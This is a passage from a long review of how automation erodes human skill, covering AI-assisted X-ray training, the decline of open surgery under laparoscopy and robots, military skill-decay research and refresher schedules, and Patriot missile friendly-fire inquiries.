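AI feedback could also cause mis-skilling, the learning of faulty skills from wrong output. On a separate set of X-rays, half of them normal, Cheng's software flagged 98% of fractures and classified 91% of all the images correctly, so it must have raised false alarms on about 16 of every 100 normal hips. While using it, the students judged 82.8% of normal hips correctly, close to the software's own 84%. A week later, without it, they judged 83.5% correctly, up from 74.1% at the start. The false alarms do not seem to have taught them to see fractures that were not there.

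### How long the gain lasts, and whether it reaches new cases

The longest delay before an unaided test in these trials was one week, in Cheng's trial. A student can remember a lesson for a week and still forget it before she sees her next hip fracture on a ward. Okumura's high detectors, a group of Japanese endoscopists, kept improving at unassisted detection over three years. This suggests that a gain could last much longer, but they kept using the software throughout.

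The evidence about lasting harm is also thin. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that the effect might disappear within hours or days. They cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still performed worse later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code with or without AI. Straight after the session, 85% of those without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with it. At a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. These results show how well students remembered their code, which is not the same as being able to program.

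Cheng and Alkattan both tested students on X-rays they had not seen before, so the students had not simply memorised the answers. But the new X-rays were very similar to the old ones. Cheng's came from the same hospital in the same year, and the students had to look for the same injury. Practice usually improves performance on similar tasks, and research on brain training gives little reason to expect that improvement to spread to other tasks. Neither trial tested whether students who had learned to find hip fractures could read a wrist X-ray better, or whether they would notice when an AI missed a fracture.

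## What has robotic surgery done to open surgical skill?

With the surgical robots in common use today, the surgeon still does the operation herself. She sits at a console a few feet from the patient and steers instruments that the robot's arms hold inside the body through small cuts. Unlike a pilot using an autopilot or a doctor using detection software, she has no automation to monitor and no advice to overrule. The skill at risk is open surgery, in which a surgeon makes a long cut and works inside the body with her own hands. It fades because surgeons now do the same operations with robots.

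Surgeons began moving away from open surgery before robots arrived. In the 1990s, hospitals widely adopted laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery for gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon holds long, thin instruments and follows them on a screen. Surgeons still need the open method when a keyhole operation goes wrong. If a surgeon at a robot's console nicks a vein, she may have to pull the robot away, cut the patient open and repair the damage by hand. Like the plant operators Bainbridge described, she needs the old skill when things are already going badly.

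### How far open surgery has declined

In *Who will repair the next open inguinal hernia?*, Rosenberg and Andresen (2026) analysed 296,864 planned groin hernia repairs from Denmark's mandatory national database. The share of one-sided repairs done by open surgery fell from about 97% in 1998–2002 to 19% in 2025. Robots accounted for less than 5% of one-sided repairs in 2025, so nearly all of the decline was due to laparoscopy.

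Three studies used trainees' records to measure how such a shift affects the practice they get. *Who will be able to perform open biliary surgery in 2025?* (Sirinek, Willis and Schwesinger, 2016) counted the open gallbladder removals that each graduating trainee had done at the two main hospitals of a Texas programme. The other two studies used the case logs that American vascular surgery trainees submit to the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits their programmes. Vascular surgeons repair aneurysms, or bulges, in the aorta, the body's main artery. In open repair, the surgeon sews an artificial tube into the aorta through a cut in the abdomen. In endovascular repair, the surgeon threads the tube up through an artery, usually from the groin. *The Impact of Endovascular Repair of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms* (Elsayed, Zarrintan and colleagues) counted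 only aneurysm repairs, while *The New Golden Age Of Aortic Training* (Lauve, DiLosa and colleagues, 2026) counted a wider group of open operations on or around the aorta.

| Average open operations per trainee | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal, Texas programme | 70.4 (1981–1990) | 3.6 (2004–2013) |
| Abdominal aneurysm repair, US vascular fellows | 36.9 (2002) | 14.7 (2019) |
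| Wider group of aortic operations, US vascular fellows | 47.7 (2007–2010) | 48.6 (2021–2024) |

The first row leaves out the open gallbladder removals that the Texas trainees did at affiliated hospitals. Including them raises the row's last figure from 3.6 to 10.2, still far below 70.

The aneurysm figures have caused a dispute. In Vascular Specialist's *Vascular trainees better prepared for open aortic practice than commonly reported*, Young Kim, a vascular surgeon at Duke University, said that "an open aorta is an open aorta", meaning that operations for blocked arteries or infections follow much the same principles as aneurysm repair. His team found that fellows graduating between 2013 and 2023 had done an average of 32.9 open aortic operations, with almost no decline over the period. About half were aneurysm repairs.

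Kim's argument is reasonable for clamping and sewing the aorta. But his figures start in 2013, 11 years into the 17-year decline that Elsayed and colleagues measured. Lauve and colleagues' steady total includes operations in which a vascular surgeon only clears a path to the spine, and they found that fellows now do fewer open aneurysm repairs. Trainees have kept much of their general practice on the open aorta but lost a good deal of their practice on aneurysms.

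National logs are less useful for prostate removal, because a trainee can get credit for very different amounts of work on a robotic operation.

*The preparedness of urologists to manage cardiopulmonary arrest during robot-assisted surgery* surveyed 50 urologists, 28 of them American, and found that 48% never used open surgery for prostate and kidney cancer. This is only a rough picture, because the sample is small and most of the urologists worked at university hospitals. In Central and Eastern Europe, open and laparoscopic prostate removal remain common because they cost less, according to Barnaś, Milecki and colleagues (2025) in *Learning curve for laparoscopic radical prostatectomy*.

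### Learning at the second console

Case logs count operations, but they don't show how much of each one the trainee did. For "Shadow Learning" (2019), Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, observed trainees in 94 operations, totaling 478 hours, at five hospitals. He then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 more hospitals, along with trainees those surgeons considered high-performing or average, according to SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), which reprints an article by Beane.

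An open operation usually needs four hands, so the senior surgeon has to give the trainee something to do. With a robot, one expert can operate alone. The trainee either stands beside the patient holding an instrument that clears smoke and fluid, or watches from a second console. UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) quotes Beane's estimate that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery.

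The second console lets the senior surgeon hand over control and take it back immediately. Beane found that surgeons corrected trainees often and publicly and intermittently took control from them, which he called "helicopter teaching". The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* reports that a trainee told him that someone whose control of the robot is taken away can only sit and think about the mistake, whereas in open surgery "you're still working". In Robohub's *Beyond safety is robotic surgery sustainable*, Beane wrote that the second console had not notably increased trainees' operating time at the hospitals he studied.

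Other surgeons value the second console more. Zhao, a surgeon at the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues interviewed trainees and seven senior surgeons, who all considered it necessary for getting the most out of teaching on the robot. The two findings are compatible because a second console lets surgeons share an operation, but the senior surgeon decides whether to do so.

A minority of Beane's trainees became skilled anyway, in ways that bent the usual rules of medical training. Some specialised in robotics very early, often in medical school, and neglected other subjects. Some practised on simulators and studied recordings, and one had watched an hour-long video perhaps 200 times. Others found hospitals or busy surgeons who let them operate with little supervision, near the limit of what they could do.

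Each route had drawbacks. Beane thought early specialists would be badly prepared to open a patient in an emergency. Simulators included too few examples of things going wrong, and at many hospitals trainees could use them only when an operating room was empty. Operating without supervision often broke hospital policy and may have put patients at risk. The other trainees struggled, but they too could legally perform robotic surgery once they finished training.

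Beane's main finding is about trainees who fail to learn robotic surgery, and only his remark about early specialists concerns open surgery. He judged skill by senior surgeons' opinions and did not measure patients' results. But he saw how much of the operating trainees did, which case logs don't show. Under the rules in ACGME's *Urology Case Log Info*, a trainee earns credit towards the required cases even for assisting at the bedside throughout a robotic prostate removal while the senior surgeon does all the work at the console.

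Urology trainees also report less independence than they used to. In *Trends in Urology Resident Surgical Autonomy* (2025), Lynch, Raman and colleagues scored 364 case logs from 11 institutions by whether the trainee had assisted, operated or taught. The scores fell slightly between 2010 and 2021 and were lowest for cancer surgery, where urologists use robots heavily. The study cannot show that robots caused the fall.

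### Do patients fare worse after open surgery?

The Danish database offers the best test of whether open surgery has become worse as it has become rarer. For the most common open technique and the most common laparoscopic one, Rosenberg and Andresen compared how often patients needed another operation within two years because the hernia had returned.

| Repeat operation within two years | 1998–2002 | 2011–2015 | 2021–2025 |
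|---|---|---|---|
| Open repair | 2.35% | 3.14% | 3.45% |
| Laparoscopic repair | 3.47% | 2.71% | 2.69% |

Laparoscopic repair was worse than open repair at first but later became better. It improved as surgeons did more of it, and open repair got worse as they did less. In 2025, 40 departments did only 1,654 open repairs in total, and 18 of them did fewer than 20 each.

Rosenberg and Andresen say the timing "strongly supports" a link between fewer operations and worse results, but other explanations fit too. Surgeons now tend to reserve open repair for older and sicker patients, or for those whose earlier surgery makes the keyhole method difficult. Nearly three-quarters of the increase had happened by 2011–2015, so the fall in open repairs from 1,948 in 2021 to 1,654 in 2025 can explain little of it. Rosenberg and Andresen did not report a comparison of busy and quiet departments, which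 would have been a more direct test.

*Beyond Volume Metrics* cites a German nationwide study of aortic surgery by Trenner and others, in which patients were less likely to die in hospitals that did more than 30 aneurysm repairs a year. But busy hospitals may also have better intensive care, and good surgeons attract more patients, so the study does not prove that practice made the surgeons better.

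Evidence about individual surgeons is weaker. *Learning curve for open surgical repair of acute type A aortic dissection* covers emergency operations on a torn aorta by 26 surgeons. Surgeons who had done more of these operations tended to lose fewer patients, but the correlation was modest (−0.34) and could be due to chance (p = 0.108). With so few surgeons, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

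Less is known about the emergency that worries Beane, when a surgeon has to abandon a keyhole operation and open the patient. In the Danish figures for 2021–2025, surgeons switched to open surgery in about one in 210 keyhole repairs of one-sided hernias. Even if inexperience with open surgery made those few operations much more dangerous, the average results of keyhole surgery would hardly change. The Danish analysis could not have detected this problem because it did not study the converted operations separately or record how much open surgery each surgeon had done.

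### Bile duct injuries and the cost of learning the robot

The clearest evidence of harm linked to robots comes from gallbladder removal, but the harm comes from learning a new skill rather than losing the old one. The surgeon has to cut the short duct joining the gallbladder to the bile duct, and may injure the bile duct by mistake. A serious injury needs major repair surgery.

Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, studied 737,908 people on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. They used 60% of the patients to develop a measure of risk and compared the operations in the other 40%. Serious bile duct injuries followed 0.72% of robotic operations and 0.23% of laparoscopic ones, a difference of about five per 1,000. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic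 Cholecystectomy*, an earlier comparison of about a million patients, found almost the same difference in these injuries, but the two studies probably share many patients. The earlier study also found the same overall rate of complications for both methods.

Defenders of the robot have argued that surgeons use it for harder cases. Mullens and colleagues answer that the injury rate was about three times higher with the robot in low-risk, medium-risk and high-risk patients alike. This gives their answer less support than it seems to, because the model probably estimated a single effect of the robot and applied it to every group. The three ratios were nearly identical (3.14, 3.13 and 3.11), and their margins of error were almost as narrow as the margin for all patients together, although each group contained only some of them. The overall difference remains after adjustment for patients' age,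 illnesses and reason for surgery, but insurance records may not capture how difficult an operation looked to the surgeon.

Inexperience is a plausible cause of the higher injury rate in robotic gallbladder removal. In *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, 87% of surgeons had done fewer than ten of these operations, and injuries became less common with experience. The study estimates that a surgeon needs between 300 and 450 robotic operations to match the laparoscopic injury rate. That estimate is uncertain because the data include only 15,145 robotic operations, so at most 50 surgeons could have done 300 each. The patients averaged about 73 years old, so the counts of each surgeon's operations probably leave out many on younger people.

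Surgeons can hardly detect this problem in their own results. Over 300 operations, a surgeon would expect about two serious injuries at the robotic rate and fewer than one at the laparoscopic rate. With numbers this small, either two injuries or none could be due to chance.

Even so, robots are becoming more common in gallbladder surgery. At the hospital described in *Through the scope, through the years*, surgeons used a robot for 1.2% of gallbladder removals in 2016 and 22.7% in 2022. Some surgeons hope the robot will let them avoid open surgery in difficult cases. If it does, they would need open skills less often, but would also get less of the practice that maintains them.

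### Learning curves and transfer

A learning curve plots a surgeon's results against the number of operations done, and researchers usually call the surgeon proficient when the curve flattens. The number of operations this takes depends heavily on the result they choose. For prostate removal, Pires, Pereira and Favorito (2024), in *Is the learning curve of the urology resident for conventional radical prostatectomy*, cite an estimate of 10 to 12 operations for a simple robotic learning curve. *Feasibility of laparoscopic radical prostatectomy initiation by a surgeon* gives 200 to 250 for open and laparoscopic removal. The gap does not show that the robot is twenty times easier to learn, because studies have measured different results, including operating time, cancer left at the edge of the removed tissue, cancer recurrence and patients' recovery of normal functions. Each can level off at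 a different point, so a surgeon may become quick long before she becomes good at removing all of the cancer.

Robotic surgery requires skills that open surgery does not, such as working from a magnified image, controlling instruments that bend like a wrist and coordinating hand controls with foot pedals. Simulation and structured courses seem to help surgeons learn these skills. The review *Learning Curves in Robotic Urological Oncological Surgery* found that learning curves appear to have become shorter or more predictable between 2020 and 2024. According to the review, more work is needed to turn simulator skill into better operations and patient outcomes.

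It is harder to establish how far these skills carry over between techniques. Most surgeons who took up the robot had presumably removed many gallbladders laparoscopically, so the gallbladder results suggest that laparoscopic skill transfers only partly to the robot. Knowledge of anatomy should help with any technique, but feeling tissue with the fingers and controlling bleeding by hand probably require open practice.

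For emergencies, the important question is whether a surgeon trained on keyhole (laparoscopic) or robotic operations can do an open one. The prostate study comes closest to addressing this, but it follows a surgeon learning laparoscopic prostate removal after leading few open ones, not a laparoscopic surgeon learning the open operation. The surgeon had already assisted at open operations and done other laparoscopic surgery, so even a good result would not show that surgeons can learn a new technique with no grounding in the old one. It would be even weaker evidence that a laparoscopic surgeon could do an open prostate removal.

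### Keeping the open skill

Some teachers try to replace the missing operations with simulation. *Vascular Anastomoses and Dissection* describes a six-part course in which trainees sew blood vessels together and separate them from the surrounding tissue on models. It responds to a drop of 54% to 83% in general surgery trainees' open vascular operations from 1999 to 2012. Sirinek and colleagues also recommended simulation, along with a video library of complicated open operations. Trainees can repeat a rare operation on models, but it is much harder to show that this helps patients years later than to show that it improves sewing on a model.

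Another proposal is to send trainees to countries where open surgery is still common. Laverty and Jindal (2022), in *Could global surgery overcome a decline in surgical cases?*, say that researchers still need to study the benefits, ethics and costs of doing this. The ethical question is serious because trainees from richer countries would be practising on patients in poorer ones.

Accreditors can also require a minimum number of open operations. ACGME's *Defined Category Minimum Numbers* (2022) requires vascular trainees graduating from 2024 onwards to have done at least 30 open abdominal operations, including 15 on the aorta, and 200 endovascular operations. The requirements for general surgeons protect open skill less. Trinity Health Michigan's *2025 Defined Category Averages* (2025) lists minimums of 85 gallbladder and bile duct operations, with no separate minimum for open ones, and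 175 laparoscopic operations of all kinds. A trainee could meet these minimums without doing an open gallbladder removal.

Rosenberg and Andresen propose concentrating open hernia repair in a few centres or with specialised surgeons, and having most trainees learn laparoscopic repair. If 16 departments shared Denmark's 1,654 open repairs, each would do about 100, compared with an average of 41 across the present 40 departments. For aneurysms, *Simulation-Based Training in Aortic Aneurysm Surgery* recommends that a centre do at least 30 repairs a year, 15 of them open. *Beyond Volume Metrics* uses the results of one small-to-medium hospital to challenge the case for centralising. One hospital's good results are weak evidence against a national pattern, though they show that low volume need not mean bad results.

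Concentrating open surgery among specialists works for planned operations, because the patient can travel to the specialist. It does not help a surgeon who has to open a bleeding patient during a robotic operation. Unless a colleague with open experience is in the building, she has to rely on her own open skills, which concentration gives her less chance to practise.

The remaining option is to keep doing open operations routinely. The centre described in *Operation time and clinical outcomes for open infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* adopted endovascular repair early but still did about half of its aneurysm repairs by open surgery for two decades. Its open results stayed stable, though the study had no comparison group. The centre's surgeons believed that open repair was better for some patients. For hernias, by contrast, keyhole repair usually causes less pain and allows a faster recovery,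 so Danish surgeons could not ethically give more patients an open repair just to stay in practice.

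## What decides whether a skill survives automation, and does practice preserve it?

Armed forces studied how people forget skills long before hospitals had detection software, because soldiers train for tasks they may never perform outside exercises. Reservists may have formal training only once or twice a year, yet they are expected to need little refresher training when called up. This research measures what happens when practice stops, though most of it does not involve automation.

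### How fast an unused skill fades

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 178 results from about 50 earlier publications. Each result compared people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period without practice. To compare different tasks, they divided the loss by the standard deviation of people's scores. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average performer down to a level that about 84% of the newly trained group had exceeded.

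| Time without practice | Results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

The losses are large, but they do not grow steadily with time. Each row comes from different studies of different tasks, so the table does not trace the decline of any one skill. Most of the studies were laboratory experiments. In their summary, Arthur and colleagues put the loss after breaks of more than a year at 1.4 standard deviations. This means that the average person did worse than about 92% of people had done before the break. Arthur and colleagues misread it as meaning that the average person performed at less than 92% of the earlier level.

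In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), Tatel gathered 1,352 results from 457 sources, all on skills that involve movement, such as putting a golf ball or inserting a breathing tube. Training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average. With little or no use, accuracy then fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months.

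Tatel also applied Arthur and colleagues' method to studies of movement skills from the same era. Within a week, people had lost only 0.13 standard deviations of accuracy, compared with 1.01 in the original analysis. Tatel suggests the original figure was higher because that analysis included artificial tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. In the larger set of studies, the length of the break explained only about 14% of the variation in lost accuracy.

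### Which part of the work the machine takes over

Automation usually ends only some of a person's practice. *What to Automate* (2013) explains that engineers describe automation by type, which is the part of a person's mental work the machine supports, and by level, which is how much control the machine has. A common scheme divides this mental work into four stages.

Suppose a ship's officer has to avoid other vessels at night. Radar gathers information and shows her where they are. A computer can then analyse that information and warn her that one ship will pass within 200 metres. A more advanced system also chooses an action, such as turning 20 degrees to starboard, and the most advanced one also turns the ship. The level of automation can vary within a stage. When choosing a course, the computer might list three options, recommend one, or settle on one unless she objects.

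An officer who has only radar still judges the danger and picks a course every time another ship approaches. If the radar fails, she loses information but knows what was happening a moment ago. With the fully automated system, she practises neither skill, and if it fails, she has to notice the failure, work out where the other ships are and choose a course before they get too close.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to test this trade-off. As automation moved from showing information towards choosing and carrying out actions, people did better in routine operation and had less work to do, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed.

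These experiments test what happens when a machine fails, so they cannot show how skill changes over years. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces. They regard these workplaces as different in kind from simple systems and essentially unpredictable. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off model against another critic, David Kaber, who had questioned its usefulness to designers. Wickens argued that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others would answer some of Kaber's concerns.

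The model fits aviation reasonably well. Flight computers plan and follow the route, and the 747 pilots in Casner's study did badly at navigating without them. Detection software only points to suspicious tissue, so the model fits the Japanese hospital, where unassisted detection held up, but not the Polish clinics, where it fell, if the software caused the fall. The model doesn't cover robotic surgery because the surgeon still makes every decision. The stage of automation probably matters for long-term skill because it determines which parts of the job people still practise.

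### How well people learned the skill, and what kind it is

*The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) reviews decades of military and laboratory studies for the American research organisation MITRE. Several older reviews it covers conclude that the best predictor of performance after a break is how well people had learned the skill before it. In a 1968 simulation of space missions, crews who had practised 60 times lost twice as much as crews who had practised 120 times. Arthur and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which people who kept practising after mastering how to strip and reassemble a machine gun forgot less.

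Extra training does not protect a skill forever. In a 1958 experiment that Gawron reviews, some students practised a tracking task for one hour and others for eight. Two years later, the two groups performed equally well. Prophet, who reviewed research on flying skills in 1976, concluded that how much people forget depends mostly on the length of the break and hardly at all on their initial skill. Well-trained people would then do better after a break because they started higher. Arthur and colleagues could not settle this because only 30 of their 178 results included information about extra practice.

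Either way, the research supports Casner and colleagues' warning that hand-flying may not last in pilots with less thorough early training.

Cognitive skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. The pilot studies show the same pattern. However, Arthur's two averages come from different experiments, and the cognitive tasks may have been harder or more artificial.

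The evidence on fixed sequences, such as the steps of a pre-flight check, conflicts. Arthur and colleagues expected people to forget these faster than continuous tasks, as earlier studies had found, but they found a smaller loss for fixed sequences (0.71 against 1.04). Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found the opposite. One reason may be that Arthur and colleagues counted both steering and problem solving as continuous tasks. If people remember how to steer but forget how to solve problems, the combined average is a poor measure of either.

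Skill at complex, mentally demanding tasks does not always fade quickly. In a 2013 experiment, individuals and teams trained on a command-and-control simulation performed only about 0.1 standard deviations worse after eight weeks. People may learn complex tasks more deeply, or they may relearn them during the test because complex tasks take longer to perform.

### How often people practise

Tatel found that people who had occasional chances to perform a task lost accuracy more slowly, but did not keep their speed any better. In a 1973 study of private and commercial pilots that Gawron describes, examiners gave the highest grades for preflight checks and take-off, which pilots do on every flight, and the lowest for rarely practised skills such as recovering from a stall and flying on instruments.

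Occasional practice may not be enough to preserve a skill. In 1967 Caines and Dainoff compared military pilots on flying duty with pilots who flew only to maintain their proficiency. The pilots who flew only for proficiency had more deficiencies, from take-off to bombing, and the greatest number were in tasks that required them to process information quickly while controlling the aircraft. Those who had flown only for proficiency for two years or more did worse than those who had done so for less time. The study did not include pilots who had stopped flying altogether, so it does not show whether proficiency flying was better than none.

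After a 1973 survey of US Army aviators, Wright suggested dropping this kind of flying. He thought the army would get better pilots at lower cost by excusing them from flying and retraining them before they returned to a unit. That can work if the army knows in advance when it will need a pilot. Someone who has to take over from a failing machine has no time to retrain, so she has to keep her skill usable throughout.

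### Feedback and noticing one's own decline

Practice probably helps more when people quickly learn how they did. A pilot who lands by hand feels a hard landing at once. An endoscopist gets a laboratory report on each growth she removes but usually hears nothing about the ones she misses, so she could practise every day without discovering that she has become less thorough. Arthur and colleagues cite earlier reviews that link skill loss to poor feedback, but they did not test the link themselves. The studies of pilots and endoscopists do not isolate the effect of feedback on how long skill lasts either.

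Automation can make the problem worse by hiding the decline, as in the invented example of the radiologist whose daily results improved while her own ability dropped. Macnamara and colleagues (2024) argue that AI assistance might speed up skill decay in experts, hinder learners and keep both from recognising it. Their paper is theoretical and calls for experiments on these effects but reports none, so it supports the idea that users fail to notice their decline but doesn't measure how often this happens.

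Evidence from pilots makes the argument more plausible. In the 1973 study, private and commercial pilots' assessments of their own skill did not predict how well they flew in three test flights. Airline pilots who fell below the licence standard without automation had also believed they were highly skilled. Neither study tested whether automation had caused the misjudgment, and people also misjudge their skill without automation. Still, the results are a good reason to test people regularly without the machine instead of relying on them to ask for retraining.

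### Deciding before the machine answers

A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's has to work one out herself, as she would if the machine failed, instead of only judging the machine's. Memory research gives some support to the distinction between producing an answer and judging one. Arthur and colleagues found a slightly smaller loss on recognition tests, in which people pick out a correct answer, than on recall tests, in which they supply it (0.85 against 0.96 standard deviations). A supervisor might therefore still recognise good advice for some time after she could no longer work out the answer herself. But the difference is small, and the comparison was between types of test, not types of practice.

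The conditions of practice may matter more. People's performance fell by 0.94 standard deviations when they were tested in the same conditions as training, and by 2.07 when something had changed, such as the location. Only four results come from changed conditions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. If the gap is real, someone who always practises with the machine's answer on screen will be at a particular disadvantage without it.

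Asking for the person's answer first also leaves a record of unassisted judgment that an employer can check. But it takes time, and people who expect the machine to correct them may answer carelessly. The experiments on skin disease and chest X-rays did not follow doctors for long enough to show whether answering first preserves skill.

### Working out a refresher interval

A training manager could use a decay curve to decide how often people need a refresher. The following example is illustrative and rests on four assumptions.

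- Training raises performance by 1.49 standard deviations, and hand-eye skill then fades along Tatel's line for accuracy.
- Cognitive skill loses one and a half times as much, roughly the ratio that Arthur and colleagues found between cognitive and physical tasks.
- Performance becomes unacceptable when people have kept less than 60% of what they gained in training.
- Each refresher restores the skill completely.

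Tatel's line starts with a loss of 0.25 standard deviations and adds 0.08 a month. After *t* months, the share of the training gain that people have lost is therefore:

hand-eye loss = (0.25 + 0.08*t*) / 1.49

cognitive loss = 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.08*t*) / 1.49

| Months without practice | Hand-eye gain kept | Cognitive gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 72% | 59% |
| 3 | 67% | 51% |
| 4 | 62% | 43% |
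| 6 | 51% | 27% |

Hand-eye skill falls to the 60% limit after about 4.3 months and cognitive skill after about 1.8. One session every four months would therefore keep hand-eye skill above the limit, but cognitive skill would be below it for more than half of each interval. Keeping the four-monthly simulator sessions and adding short diagnosis exercises every seven weeks might be cheaper than running the simulator more often, because the exercises need less equipment.

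The intervals depend heavily on how much of their gain people must keep. If they must keep 70%, the intervals shrink to about two and a half months for hand-eye skill and less than three weeks for cognitive skill.

Better initial training has the opposite effect. Suppose a longer course raises the initial gain by half, to about 2.24 standard deviations, while the monthly loss stays the same, as Prophet's conclusion implies. People would then take nearly 14 months to fall to the original 60% standard in hand-eye skill and about eight months in cognitive skill, so the time between refreshers would more than triple.

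Real refresher schedules need better data than this. Tatel's tasks mixed fine control with remembered steps, so skill at steering alone may fade more slowly. Most people in these studies had also just learned the task, so a veteran pilot might need refreshers much less often. The straight line is also an assumption, and DSTO's *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, a study for the Australian army, warns that the way planners represent skill loss greatly affects their results. An employer could replace the assumed line with its own by testing people without the machine at different intervals after training.

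### Simulators, manual work and days with the AI off

Refresher training has the best evidence of the three, partly because people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Gardlin and Sitterley's 1972 review, which Gawron cites, found that people typically regained their old level with fewer than half the practice attempts they first needed. In the simulated space launch, one warm-up improved performance and five restored it. In a 1971 study, commercial pilots whose skills had slipped needed on average about 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half of flying to become proficient again.

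Results with soldiers are more mixed. Vineberg tested 200 American soldiers right after basic training and again six weeks later, when their performance had dropped by 18% to 26%. In a 1976 study, Leonard, Wheaton and Cohen found that army personnel who had refresher training did better than others on some tasks but not all.

Refreshers do not always need expensive equipment. Grimsley trained 60 army trainees on a missile launch control station, using either a working panel, a panel without power or a reproduction. All three groups forgot about the same amount and needed about the same retraining. In a 1974 experiment on landing a spacecraft, people who rehearsed without a moving display showed no significant loss after four months. Cheap exercises like these suit the steps of a procedure, but they may be less useful for practising spotting an unexpected failure.

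Crews need to refresh individual skills as well as teamwork. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025) trained 27 teams of three students on a simulated oil-rig rescue (*A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*). After an average of 73 days, some students first performed a ten-minute mission alone, controlling every vehicle and worker, while others went straight back to working as a team. The teams that went straight back to teamwork had lost the most skill. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a brief solo exercise can protect a crew's performance. Cooke and others had earlier found that three-person teams controlling a simulated drone lost some of their coordination within ten weeks, then soon recovered it. How members interacted explained that decline better than individual competence did, so solo practice is unlikely to be enough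 for every kind of teamwork.

The evidence that scheduled manual work preserves skill is weaker. The best evidence is still Haslbeck and Hörmann's comparison of short-haul and long-haul pilots, which did not assign pilots at random. A trial could assign otherwise similar pilots to hand-fly either two or ten approaches a month and test them all a year later.

The evidence for days with the AI off is mostly opinion. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) surveyed 118 specialists in lung procedures in ten countries. Of these, 84% supported training sessions without AI, and 70% supported governance rules that include a minimum number of procedures without it. AI was still uncommon in their field, so most were predicting a problem they had not yet seen. Marchi and Corbetta cite the FAA as a precedent, claiming that it requires pilots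 to fly a minimum number of hours by hand, but the FAA only recommends hand-flying.

The Polish colonoscopy results do not support alternating days with and without AI either. A better test would vary what doctors do on the days without AI, such as by having a colleague review some of their recordings and tell them what they missed.

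## What is known directly about people who supervise weapons?

Research on how soldiers forget skills covers those who strip machine guns and work launch consoles, but not those who supervise a weapon that can pick its own targets. Direct evidence about these supervisors comes mostly from accidents involving the Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Official inquiries established what happened in two of these accidents. A psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades has described how its crews trained, and researchers have compared the Patriot with a similar naval system. Only a few experiments are relevant, and the best known did not use serving soldiers.

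### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's computer recognises missiles partly by the way they fly and partly by their failure to answer an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system should answer automatically. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

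The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training, but that training covered mainly generic threats, with little on Iraqi threats or on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed.

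Firing doctrine and training were only one of eight contributory factors the board listed. The computer's criteria were too broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relayed messages by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the traffic around them. They had not received the codes for an IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

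When the machine was wrong, the crew responded as they had been trained to. The inquiries give no indication that these soldiers had once been good at spotting false alarms and then lost the ability.

### Two accounts of the F/A-18

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, then made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

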